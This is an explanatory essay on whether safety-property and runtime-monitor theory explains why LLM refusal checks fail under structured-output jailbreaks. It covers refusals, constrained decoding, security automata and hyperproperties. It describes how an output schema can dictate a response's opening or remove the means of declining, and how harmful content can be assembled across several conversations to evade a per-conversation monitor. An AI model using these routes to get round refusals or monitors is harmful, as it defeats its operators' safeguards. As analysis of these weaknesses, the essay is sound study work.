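# Do safety properties and runtime enforcement explain why refusal checks fail on structured-output jailbreaks?

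## What is being claimed, and what are refusals and structured outputs?

Runtime enforcement is the branch of computer security that studies monitors, which are programs that watch another program as it runs and step in before it breaks a rule. In one of the field's best-known results, Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is roughly a rule for which any violation shows at some finite point in the run and nothing later can repair it. Schneider and Bowen Alpern defined the term formally in 1985.

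Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have safeguards too. The most visible is the refusal, in which the model declines a dangerous request, usually in its first few words. A known weakness is that some models supply harmful content they would otherwise refuse to give when the caller dictates the output format. Schneider's theorem seems to explain this, since a refusal and a monitor both have to act before the whole response exists. But the claim that refusals fail because of the theorem can mean at least three different things, which can't all be true.

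### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the response, or the response reaches a length limit.

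Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, write this process as a product of probabilities. For a prompt x and a response of three tokens, it comes to

p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

where the bar means "given". Each token depends on the prompt and on every token already written.

Suppose a prompt asks for a citrus fruit, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "An" 0.4 (the figures are invented). After "A", "lemon" has a probability of 0.5 and "lime" has most of the rest. After "An", "orange" has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, picks "A" and then "lemon", a pair with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. "An orange" is more likely, at 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, but greedy decoding can't produce it after starting with "A". Sampling, the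 other common method, draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so it would start with "An" 40% of the time. With either method, the basic loop never goes back to revise a token, so a small early choice affects everything after it. This is why the opening of a response matters so much for refusals.

In enforcement theory, the full sequence of tokens is called a trace, and the part produced so far is a prefix. These terms fit models that write from left to right. They fit diffusion language models less well, because those models refine a whole stretch of text over a series of denoising steps and may settle later words of a response before the first ones. Constraints on their output also have to work differently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies them at each denoising step.

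### Refusals that the model writes, and refusals that a classifier imposes

A refusal is a response, or a signal from the provider's system, that declines a request. These are different mechanisms, and API documentation (the instructions for developers who call a model from their own programs) describes them separately.

When the model itself refuses a prompt, it generates text such as "I can't help with that" token by token, as it does any other answer. Training has made those words likely after that kind of prompt. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, in the Claude documentation, lists these refusals as standard text responses. A program that receives one has to recognise it from its wording.

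The other sort comes from a classifier, a separate system that looks for violations of the provider's policies. The classifier ends the response and attaches a machine-readable stop signal, "refusal", instead of writing an apology into the text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes that signal from the one for a response that ended naturally. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal can arrive before any output or part-way through, and developers should discard any text before it. One sample response in the documentation is a greeting that breaks off after a single word, followed by the refusal signal.

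Anthropic warns that harmless cybersecurity and biology work can trigger these classifiers, and it gives developers a way to send a declined request to another Claude model.

### Structured output

Structured output exists for developers who want to feed a model's answers straight into other software. The order of a name and phone number matters little to a person reading a chatbot's answer, but it matters to a program.

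The example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* is a sales email. John Smith is interested in the Enterprise plan and would like a demonstration next Tuesday. The developer wants to turn this into a database entry, so the request carries a schema, a description of the form that the output must take. This schema calls for four fields: a name, an email address and a plan, all as text, and a true-or-false value for whether the sender asked for a demonstration. All four fields are compulsory, and the schema rules out any others. The model's reply, in the notation called JSON, looks like this:

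```json
{"name": "John Smith", "email": "john@example.com", "plan_interest": "Enterprise", "demo_requested": true}
```

Without the schema, the same model might put a friendly sentence before the object, leave out the plan, or write "yes" where the database requires "true". Any of these could break the program. OpenAI similarly says its version of the feature lets developers stop worrying about missing fields and invented values.

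A developer can describe the format in the prompt, but the model may not comply. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which studies this prompt-only approach, identifies the main technical alternative as constrained decoding, which masks tokens so that the output has to fit a grammar. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, the provider compiles the schema into a grammar that limits which tokens are valid at each step. Anthropic also adds an instruction to the prompt explaining the format.

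In the contact example, the constraint is tighter at some points in the output than at others. At the start, the only token allowed is one that opens an object, in effect a curly bracket. Every other token gets a probability of zero, whatever probability the model gave it. The grammar then fixes the name of the first field letter by letter. Nearly any text is allowed inside the quotation marks that follow, so the model's own probabilities determine the text there. The value of the last field can only be "true" or "false". The caller's schema also sets the order of the fields.

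None of this ensures that the contents make sense. If someone submits a pancake recipe with the contact schema, there is no name to extract, but the name field is still required. OpenAI warns that a model given unrelated input will still try to fit the schema and may make things up. It advises telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases, such as empty values or a set sentence.

Commercial versions of constrained decoding have gaps. Providers support only part of the schema language, and when *ExtractBench* tried a 369-field schema for company filings, it got no valid output. Anthropic's grammar covers only the response itself, so a model that reasons in a separate passage first can use free text there. OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions for refusals. OpenAI returns them in a separate field because a refusal need not follow the schema. Anthropic lets the refusal message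 take precedence over the schema in responses that carry the "refusal" stop signal, which its classifiers produce. The providers built these exceptions around constrained decoding, which itself only removes tokens.

### Jailbreaks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out content it would normally refuse to provide. The benchmark applies known techniques to requests in eleven hazard categories and compares each system's results with its results on the unmodified requests. It scores systems by how often they produce violating content, which is a better measure than counting refusals because a response can contain both an apology and the forbidden material.

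A structured-output jailbreak uses an output-format constraint to obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. A definition that mentions only prompts does not quite fit, because a schema can be in a separate part of the request from the user's message. Apostol Vassilev's broader description of misuse, in a presentation on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology website, fits better. It describes misuse as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

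### Two meanings of "prefix-level check"

People who compare refusals with runtime monitors tend to say that both are "checks on a prefix". That phrase is ambiguous, and much of the argument depends on which meaning they intend.

An opening-only check runs one test, on only the first k tokens of a response, y₁ to yₖ, where k is fixed. An every-prefix monitor tests the whole response so far each time a token is added, starting with y₁, then y₁y₂, then y₁y₂y₃, and so on to the end.

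For example, a bakery's recipe assistant might be forbidden to mention marzipan. A customer asks for a fruit cake recipe, and the sixtieth token of the reply is "marzipan". An opening-only check with an eight-token window passes the reply. An every-prefix monitor also reads only prefixes, but it checks all of them, so it stops the reply at the sixtieth token, before the word reaches the customer.

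Schneider's theorem is about the monitor that keeps reading. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), the closest recent work on language models, is about the same kind of monitor. Their monitor reads the sequence of actions so far and the one about to happen, then either allows that action or stops the program. They distinguish it from what they call a guard, which judges a complete output before anyone uses it.

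Classifier refusals that can cut off a response partway resemble an every-prefix monitor, except that a caller who receives the text as it is produced may already have the earlier part. Refusals written by the model are harder to categorize because no separate program inspects the first eight tokens. Calling such a refusal an opening-only check treats the model's choice of opening words as the test and assumes that the model rarely changes course later. The generation loop allows a model to stop and decline in its third paragraph, so checking that assumption requires measuring how often models do this.

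### Three versions of the claim

Schneider proved a theorem about programs in general and did not have refusals or schemas in view. Anyone who uses it to explain structured-output jailbreaks is applying it to something new, and the application can be wrong even though the theorem is right. There are three ways to make the application:

1. Harmlessness is not a safety property, so no monitor that can only stop a response is able to enforce it.
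2. A refusal tests only the opening of a response, and stands in for a requirement on the whole of it.
3. Harmlessness could be enforced, but structured output breaks the conditions that enforcement needs.

In Version 1, the failure comes from the rule itself. For this to be true, harmlessness would have to resemble an example in Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. No finite record of payments can break that requirement, because a missing confirmation might still come. If "never produce harmful content" is the same kind of rule, even an every-prefix monitor with perfect judgment will fail, on ordinary prose as much as on JSON.

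This claim is different from a result that Amer and colleagues prove. Their monitors deal only with rules that correspond to safety properties, and the obstacle they find is computational. For some of these rules, no algorithm can decide whether a given sequence is a violation, so no monitor can stop every violation while letting everything else through. A reader can accept that proof and still reject version 1, which is a claim about what a prefix can reveal, however much computing power the monitor has.

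Under version 2, the rule may be enforceable, and the fault lies in the check. A refusal depends only on how the response begins, although it looks like a judgment on the whole response. That works as long as responses that begin compliantly are the harmful ones and responses that begin with an apology stay harmless. A schema that dictates the opening interferes with the part that the check relies on. Schneider's theorem is then only indirectly relevant, because it describes what a monitor could achieve by reading every prefix, which a refusal doesn't do.

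According to version 3, refusal checks fail because the setting does not meet the conditions that enforcement theorems require. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that stops every harmful action and no harmless run, provided that someone has specified which actions are harmful and that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. Ray, who writes about AI agents that send emails and move money, adds that exact enforcement assumes a judge that is always right. A program can judge a spending cap exactly by adding up the transfers, but a ban on emailing personal information to strangers requires someone or something to decide what counts as personal information, and real judges err. Ray also finds that error rates measured on ordinary inputs do not hold when an attacker rewrites what the judge reads. A format constraint might have this effect by presenting the content in a form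 that the judge handles badly. It might also violate the condition that the monitor can stop each action, by removing the means of declining.

Versions 1 and 3 contradict each other, since version 1 denies that harmlessness is enforceable and version 3 assumes that it is. Version 2 is compatible with either. The three versions also call for different repairs. If harmlessness is not a safety property, developers need something stronger than a monitor that stops a response, such as an edit automaton, which can hold back steps and insert others. If the check stops reading too early, they need a monitor that keeps reading. If the format breaks enforcement, a monitor that does well on free text should do measurably worse once a schema is in force, and the repair has to start with what the schema allows.

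## What is a safety property, and what can a monitor enforce?

Whether harmlessness is a safety property depends on the term's technical meaning, which differs from the everyday sense of "safety". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in 1977. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens while a program runs, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. Neither has to involve danger. "Serve customers in the order they arrive" is a safety property, because the bad thing is serving someone ahead of a person who came first. "Every customer eventually gets served" is a liveness property.

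### The 1985 definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) replaces "good things" and "bad things", which are too vague to prove theorems about, with conditions on sequences. It models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, or trace. If the program ends, its final state repeats forever, so the trace is still infinite. A property is the set of traces that a requirement allows.

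Let Inf be the set of all infinite traces and Fin the set of all finite ones. For a trace σ, let σ[..i] be its first i steps, and let σ[..i]β be those steps followed by β. Then P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ ∈ Inf: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Inf: σ[..i]β ∉ P)

In words, if a trace breaks the requirement, then for some finite i, every possible continuation of its first i steps breaks the requirement too. Those i steps are a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing "irremediable", meaning that no later step can undo it.

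P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α ∈ Fin: ∃β ∈ Inf: αβ ∈ P

However the run has started, some continuation still satisfies the requirement. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes at all.

The bad thing in a safety property has to happen at an identifiable point, but the good thing in a liveness property doesn't. For example, starvation freedom requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so no single moment completes it.

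Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, illustrate the definitions with examples by Martin Rem about infinite strings of letters. These are four of them:

| Requirement | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first letter is a | Safety | A wrong first letter is a bad prefix |
| The letter a appears finitely often | Liveness | Any beginning can continue with b forever |
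| The letter a appears infinitely often | Liveness | Any beginning can continue with a forever |
| The first letter is a, and some later letter is not | Neither | It can fail in two different ways |

The last requirement is neither a liveness property nor a safety property. It isn't a liveness property because a string that starts with b violates it beyond repair. It isn't a safety property because the string aaaa… also violates it, but never beyond repair at any point, since the next letter could always be a b.

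### Splitting a requirement in two

Mixed requirements like that one are common. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short once the definitions are stated in terms of topology, which is roughly the mathematics of nearness.

Two traces are near each other if they agree for a long stretch at the start. Each basic open set then consists of all the traces that share a given finite prefix, such as all the strings that begin with abba. An open set is any union of these, and a closed set is the complement of an open set. So P is closed if every trace outside P has a finite prefix whose continuations all lie outside P, which is the definition of safety. A set is dense if it has a member in every nonempty open set. This means that it contains some continuation of every finite prefix, which is the definition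 of liveness.

For any property P, let cl(P), the closure of P, be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. It contains P, and it is the smallest safety property that does. Now let L be P together with every trace that lies outside cl(P). In the form that Manolios and Trefler give the argument, the intersection is

cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ not cl(P)) = P ∪ ∅ = P

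We still need to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, then every continuation of α lies outside cl(P), because its prefix α has no continuation in P, and is therefore in L.

For Rem's mixed requirement, the safety part is "the first letter is a" and the liveness part is "some letter is not a". A more practical requirement, that a program finishes with the right answer, splits into never finishing with a wrong answer (safety) and finishing at all (liveness).

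Finding a liveness requirement in a rule doesn't show that a monitor can't enforce the rule. For that, the rule as a whole has to fail the definition of safety. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the program has at least two possible states. For example, "the first letter is a" is a safety property, but it is also the intersection of "the first letter is a, or the string ends in endless a's" and "the first letter is a, or the string ends in endless b's", because no string can end both ways.

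### Why prefix-closed is not enough

The common use of "safety property" as another name for a prefix-closed set is only half right. A prefix-closed set contains every prefix of each of its traces.

The shortcut only makes sense if finite traces can be members of the set, which they can't in the 1985 setting. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish that setting from a later one in which both the trace and its continuation may be finite or infinite, and the continuation may be empty. For example, "all infinite traces that begin with a" is a safety property if only infinite traces exist, but not if finite traces are also allowed, because the empty trace is outside the set and still has continuations inside it.

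In the wider setting, every safety property is prefix-closed. Suppose a safety property P contains σ but not some prefix τ of σ. By the definition of safety, τ has a bad prefix, all of whose continuations lie outside P. But σ is one of those continuations, which is a contradiction.

Not every prefix-closed property is a safety property. The set of all finite traces is prefix-closed, because every prefix of a finite trace is finite. An infinite trace lies outside the set, but all its finite prefixes lie inside, so it has no bad prefix. This set is the requirement that the program eventually stops, a standard example of liveness.

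A safety property must also be limit-closed, which means that if every member of an ever-lengthening series of prefixes is in the set, the infinite trace they approach must be in it too. Guerraoui and Ruppert, in *Linearizability Is Not Always a Safety Property*, include this requirement in their definition and show that specialists have overlooked it. Their counterexample is an object that picks a hidden positive whole number k when it is first called, answers "true" to the first k calls, and answers "false" from then on. Any finite run of "true" answers is possible because k could be larger, but an endless run is impossible because k is always finite. They name two published papers that called linearizability, a standard correctness condition for shared data, a safety property without excluding objects like this one. Linearizability is a safety property for objects that have only finitely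 many options at each step.

The shortcut is harmless for language model responses, because a length limit makes them all finite. If a finite response breaks a prefix-closed requirement, every extension of it does too, so the response is its own bad prefix. A rule for chatbots is therefore a safety property exactly when no text that breaks it can be the beginning of a longer text that follows it.

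### Schneider's three conditions

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider asked which policies an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor can only watch a program and stop it. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead, so compilers and other tools that analyse a program's code in advance don't count as execution monitors.

Schneider defines a policy broadly, as any yes-or-no condition on the whole set of traces a program can produce, so that the answer isn't true by definition. He then derives what must be true of a policy if a monitor enforces it. Let "ok" be the test the monitor applies to a trace.

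1. The program satisfies the policy exactly when ok(σ) holds for every trace σ it can produce.
2. If ok(τ) fails for a finite trace τ, then ok(τσ) fails for every continuation σ.
3. If ok(σ) fails, then ok(σ[..i]) fails for some finite i.

Condition 1 holds because a monitor observes only one run. This condition alone excludes some familiar policies, such as forbidding a program to leak a secret number. If the program prints "4", whether that is a leak depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information. Condition 3 holds because a monitor that rejects a run must do so after finitely many steps.

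Under the second condition, the monitor must reject a run for good even when a later step might put things right. Schneider's reason is that the program might stop before that step. If it stops just after the monitor has let τ through, then τ is the complete run, and it breaks the policy.

One of his examples is an online seller who must provide a service after the customer pays. The run "pay, serve" satisfies this policy, and the run "pay" violates it. A monitor that lets the payment through can't make the seller deliver, so it can rule out "pay" only by blocking the payment, which also blocks every honest sale. A monitor can enforce the weaker policy that, once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except serve that customer, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. An edit automaton can also hold the payment back until the seller is about to provide the service.

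To prove the theorem, let σ be any trace that fails the test. By condition 3, some finite prefix σ[..i] also fails, and by condition 2, so does every continuation of that prefix. Every violating trace therefore has a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property by definition. This means that no execution monitor can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

Here, a monitor "enforces" a policy if it stops every run that violates the policy and no others. A monitor can always guarantee a policy by enforcing a stricter one that is a safety property, but it will then stop some runs that comply with the original policy. In the extreme case, it stops every run. Schneider notes that monitors advertised as preventing information leaks work this way, by enforcing a safety property that implies the absence of leaks.

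### An automaton that guards a code

Schneider also described a standard form for such monitors, the security automaton. It has a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each step allowed in the current state. If the table has no entry for the program's next step, the monitor ends the run before that step happens. His smallest example enforces the policy that a program sends no messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the table has no entry for sending in the second state.

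The design goes back to Alpern and Schneider (1987), whose *Recognizing safety and liveness* studies Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton can reject a sequence in two ways. It may reach a symbol for which it has no transition, which corresponds to a bad thing happening, or it may stop returning to certain "accepting" states, which corresponds to a good thing that fails to keep happening. If we remove any states from which it can never accept a sequence and make all the remaining states accepting, it can reject only in the first way. The automaton then specifies a safety property, which is the closure of the property it originally specified.

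For a case closer to chatbots, suppose an assistant for a block of flats must never print the access code 7391. This is a safety property because once the four digits have appeared in a row, nothing the assistant prints afterwards can undo the violation. The automaton needs four states, each named after the part of the code that the latest characters match. Assume for now that every digit is a separate token.

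| Current state | Next is 7 | Next is 3 | Next is 9 | Next is 1 | Next is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | none | none | none | none |
| 7 | 7 | 73 | none | none | none |
| 73 | 7 | none | 739 | none | none |
| 739 | 7 | none | none | no transition | none |

If the assistant now tries to print "Gate 737391", the word "Gate" leaves the automaton in the state "none". The first 7 moves it to "7", and the 3 moves it to "73". The second 7 doesn't continue the code but could start it, so the automaton goes back to "7" rather than to "none". The next 3 and 9 bring it to "739". That state has no transition for 1, so the monitor ends the run and the resident sees "Gate 73739".

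The automaton must return to "7" at that point. If it fell back to "none", it would read 3, 9 and 1 without recognising any of them as part of the code, and the code would go out.

Real vocabularies often have tokens of several digits. The monitor can handle these by running each token's characters through the table before releasing it, and blocking the whole token if any character leads to the missing entry.

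This monitor enforces its policy perfectly, but the policy may not be what the building's manager had in mind. The resident now has the first three digits and needs at most ten guesses for the last. The automaton would also allow "7-3-9-1" and "seven three nine one". Schneider warns of the same problem in the file example, where the automaton enforces the intended rule only if "send" is defined to cover every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. The theorem applies once a policy has been written down, but writing it correctly is a separate problem, and may be most of the problem for a rule like "never produce harmful content".

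### Safety properties that no monitor can enforce

The theorem holds in only one direction, because a monitor can fail to enforce a rule even when that rule is a safety property. A monitor's failure therefore doesn't show by itself what kind of rule it was meant to enforce. Schneider notes this and lists what a monitor needs in order to work.

Enforcement also requires target control, the ability to stop the program from taking further steps. His counterexample is a rule that nobody should have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because once the limit has passed, the violation is permanent. But a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because ending the run stops the step count from rising.

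Basin and colleagues made this precise in 2012 by dividing steps into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. It can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can block the login that would break the rule. A rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units is not enforceable, because a clock tick breaks it. The monitor can record that violation but can't prevent it.

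Schneider's next requirement is the integrity of the monitor. The monitor must be isolated so that the program can't tamper with its state. If the assistant could reset the automaton from "739" to "none", the final 1 would pass. The monitor's input must also be correct and complete. An automaton that reads only the chat window can't stop the assistant from putting the code in an email.

The last requirement is bounded memory. A security automaton can in theory have infinitely many states, and some safety properties need them, such as a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, since that sum can grow without limit. Schneider didn't expect this to matter in practice, because the policies people want tend to need little storage. The automaton for 7391 needs two bits.

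A monitor is also limited by how it can intervene. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider observed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a monitor can't enforce a policy that its own intervention would break. A monitor that can only end the run can't enforce "the program must never end", even though that is a safety property in their model, which counts ending as a step. It also can't enforce "the program must do a certain thing before it ends". The third version of the claim about refusals, in which the output format removes the means of declining, depends on this kind of limit.

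### What the monitor has to compute

The definition of safety does not require that anyone be able to recognise a bad prefix. Mahesh Viswanathan noticed this gap in a doctoral thesis in 2000, and *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring* (Kim, Kannan and colleagues, 2002), co-written by Viswanathan, gives an example based on it.

In their example, a trace can spell out a computer program, then the letter a, then an input for that program, and then the letter b forever. The property allows such a trace only if the program would eventually halt on that input. It also allows traces in which the b's never start. This is a safety property because, if the program would run forever, nothing after the first b can repair the trace. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program halts, so no monitor can be relied on to recognise the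 bad prefix. Kim and colleagues therefore count a safety property as monitorable only if some algorithm can confirm every bad prefix in finite time, even if it never gives an answer about the good ones.

Hamlen and colleagues state the requirement as a fourth condition alongside Schneider's three. There must be an algorithm that, given any finite trace, always finishes and determines whether ok holds. The rules in Amer and colleagues' proof fail this condition.

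The four conditions together define the class of co-recursively enumerable policies. For these, an algorithm can discover in finite time that a program breaks the policy, but it may search forever if the program complies. Hamlen and colleagues show how to turn this search into a monitor. After the program's first n steps, the monitor runs the search for n steps and rejects the program if it finds a violation. Each check is guaranteed to finish, but the monitor may detect a violation very late.

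For this reason, Hamlen and colleagues treat the class as an upper bound. Their example is a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another. The policy is that no program uses the resource after giving it up. One possible test rejects the announcement if the program could ever use the resource again. That is what the service needs to know, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Another test rejects the first use after the announcement. This test is easy to compute and meets all four conditions, but by the time it rejects anything, two programs may have the resource at once. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a policy is truly enforceable only if the program and its monitor together never break it.

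Basin and colleagues give three necessary and sufficient conditions for enforcement by monitors that can only stop a run. Every violation must contain a bad prefix that ends in a step the monitor can prevent. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace still has an allowed continuation. And the empty trace must comply, since a monitor can't prevent a violation that exists before the program has done anything. The rule about the access code meets all three conditions if the monitor reads each token before the resident does. The monitor can block the final 1, a simple text search finds the code, and an assistant hasn't revealed the code before it prints anything.

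## Is "never produce harmful content" a safety property?

"Never produce harmful content" has the form of a safety property, "some bad thing never happens", but it doesn't specify the bad thing. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates the 1985 definition as two tests. The bad thing must be irremediable and finitely observable, meaning that it can be detected in finite time. For a chatbot's responses, the results of these tests depend on when the harm happens.

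Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot from sending customers scam messages. A customer asks what delivery scams look like, and the chatbot writes: "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £2 fee at our website to release it. That is a typical scam. Couriers don't collect fees by text message." The first two sentences are a scam message, and the last two warn the customer about it.

### Harm on display

If the harm happens as soon as the scam message is on the screen, the violation is complete at the words "release it", and the warning can't undo it. The text up to that point is therefore a bad prefix, and the rule is a safety property.

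Amer and colleagues define their monitors' policies so that if a text is forbidden, every longer text that begins with it is forbidden too. Such a policy can still take context into account, as long as the context comes first. For example, "Here is an example of a scam:" might make a scam message acceptable if it appears before the message, but not after.

This reading fits information that is dangerous in itself. A resident who has read the access code 7391 still knows it after reading an apology. Much of what people seek through jailbreaks is information of this kind. Version 1 of the claim, that harmlessness is not a safety property, is false for such information.

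### A response judged as a whole

The bank might prefer a more lenient rule that applies only to the finished response and allows a scam message if the response also includes a warning. If q is the scam message and w is the warning, the rule forbids q as a complete response but allows qw. A text that breaks the rule can therefore be the beginning of a longer text that obeys it. The permitted set isn't prefix-closed, so the rule is not a safety property.

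A monitor that can only stop the response has the same problem here as with Schneider's online seller. If it lets q through, the response may end before the warning, perhaps because the connection drops. If it blocks q, it also blocks every response that would have gone on to give the warning.

If adding a warning can make any text comply, the rule is a pure liveness property, with no bad prefixes. A length limit creates some bad prefixes, but they don't help the monitor. Suppose a response can have at most 100 tokens and the warning takes 12. A response that contains q and reaches 89 tokens without starting the warning can no longer comply. The monitor could stop it after 88 tokens, but then the customer would have a scam message and no warning, which is the violation the monitor is meant to prevent.

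The bank can turn the rule into a safety property by requiring the warning to come first. The new rule allows wq and forbids qw, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the last word of any scam message that has no warning before it. But the new rule also forbids responses like the one above, which the bank considered acceptable.

Judging a whole response causes this problem only when later text can cancel earlier text. For example, a rule against revealing more than two digits of the access code depends on everything in the response, but it is still a safety property because later text can't reduce the number of digits already revealed.

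The lenient rule supports version 1, but it fits jailbreaks poorly. A jailbreak that produced a scam message with a disclaimer wouldn't violate the rule, though the user could delete the disclaimer before sending the message to other people.

### Delivery of a complete message

Amer and colleagues model delivery with a special action, written "!", that is not part of any message. When the system takes this action, it sends the text it has just written to a person who reads it or a machine that runs it.

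In this model, the bank's lenient rule forbids delivering q without a warning. The trace "q !" breaks the rule permanently, because a delivered message can't be recalled. The trace "q w !" complies, and so does q alone, since the customer hasn't received anything yet. The lenient rule is now a safety property, although it allows the same finished responses as before.

Any rule about finished responses, however odd, can become a safety property if delivering the response counts as a step. A trace then breaks the rule only if the system delivers a forbidden message, which happens at a definite step, and no later step can undo it. Hamlen and colleagues get a similar effect by counting a program's ending as a step, which makes a finished run and an unfinished one different traces. Knowing that a rule is a safety property therefore doesn't help much in judging how hard it is to enforce.

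A monitor may not be able to reach a verdict until the last step. After q, a warning might still come, so the monitor has to wait until the system is about to take the "!" action. That is early enough if the customer hasn't seen any of the text. But if a chatbot displays each token as the model produces it, the customer has already seen the text by then, and the monitor can't block it. This approach therefore works only with software that withholds the response until it is complete.

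Some systems already deliver their output all at once. The email assistant in Ray's running example sends the whole body of an email in one irreversible action, so a monitor can read all of it first. Structured output is similar when a program receives it, because most programs can't use a JSON object until the closing bracket arrives. But a caller trying to extract forbidden content can read the object as it streams in.

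### Harm from several conversations combined

A resident who wants the access code could ask for one digit in each of four conversations. The automaton from the previous section would allow all four replies because it only looks for 7391 within a single response.

Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example of a system that stores a secret by splitting it into k shares. Anyone with all k shares can reconstruct the secret, so the system must never output all of them across all its runs. The system can break this rule even if no single run outputs every share.

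A system can be modeled as the set T of all the traces it can produce. The system satisfies an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P, meaning each trace satisfies P on its own. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of acceptable systems. The system satisfies H if T ∈ H.

The rule about shares has to be a hyperproperty. Suppose there are two shares, trace a outputs only the first, and trace b outputs only the second. The rule allows a system that can only produce a and a system that can only produce b, so any ordinary property that expresses the rule must contain both traces. But that property also accepts the system {a, b}, which gives out both shares. A hyperproperty can include {a} and {b} and leave out {a, b}.

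Clarkson and Schneider extend the definition of safety to hyperproperties by letting the bad thing be a finite set M of finite traces. Write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. Then H is a safety hyperproperty if and only if

∀T: T ∉ H ⇒ (∃M: M ≤ T and ∀T′: M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ H)

If k traces are always enough for M, they call H a k-safety hyperproperty. The rule about k shares is one example.

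One reply is that a monitor with access to all the conversations can treat them as one trace. A theorem by Clarkson and Schneider supports this. If we run k copies of a system side by side and treat their k current states as a single state, any k-safety hyperproperty of the original system becomes an ordinary safety property of the combined one. They use the theorem to verify systems, which means considering every possible combination of k runs. A chatbot provider's monitor has an easier task because it only has to consider conversations that actually take place. If it treats them as one trace, "no resident ever receives all four digits" is an ordinary safety property, and the reply with the last missing digit completes the bad prefix.

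A monitor that sees only one conversation at a time therefore can't detect combined harm. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish monitors that can't observe the relevant events from monitors that observe them but can't compute the answer. This monitor is the first kind, so more computing power won't help.

This reply is limited because the theorem requires a fixed k, and an attacker can choose how many pieces to ask for. Clarkson and Schneider show that the rule "for any k, never output all k shares" is a safety hyperproperty but not a k-safety hyperproperty for any k. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies a monitor that handles an unlimited number of sessions one after another. It finds that enforcement is undecidable in general but gives an algorithm for safety properties. It also points out that shutting a system down can't guarantee privacy,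 because an attacker can learn something from the shutdown.

Memory is another difficulty. A simple monitor would store every trace and compare each new one with all the others, so it would need more and more memory and time. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) shows that a monitor can often discard most of the traces. If the rule is that all traces must agree on some value, the monitor only needs to keep the first trace. For other rules the growth is unavoidable. A monitor for the access code needs to store only which digits each resident has received, but for harmful content in general, it isn't known in advance which pieces will fit together.

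In practice, developers narrow the search by grouping or summarising interactions. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), standard monitors do poorly when an attacker spreads the evidence over many user accounts. Its system groups each new request with similar ones from all users, and a second monitor judges the group. This adds little delay for most requests, but the slowest 1% take noticeably longer. Anthropic describes a system that summarises individual interactions, then uses the summaries to look for harm across many of them. One of its examples is a request to click a button on a website, which could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

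Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that people can assemble forbidden material from permissible outputs obtained in separate conversations. They acknowledge that a person must often already know a good deal about what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. For example, asking for a message one letter at a time is pointless, because only someone who already has the message knows which letters to request.

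### Safety properties that no algorithm can check

A rule can be a safety property even though no algorithm can recognise its bad prefixes, as in the halting example from Kim and colleagues. Ray's theorem about agents covers a monitor that acts before each step and has reliable answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the run. Such a monitor can exactly enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property, it allows at least one run, and an algorithm with those answers can tell good prefixes from bad ones. Choosing when harm happens determines whether the policy is a safety property, but not whether an algorithm can recognise its bad prefixes.

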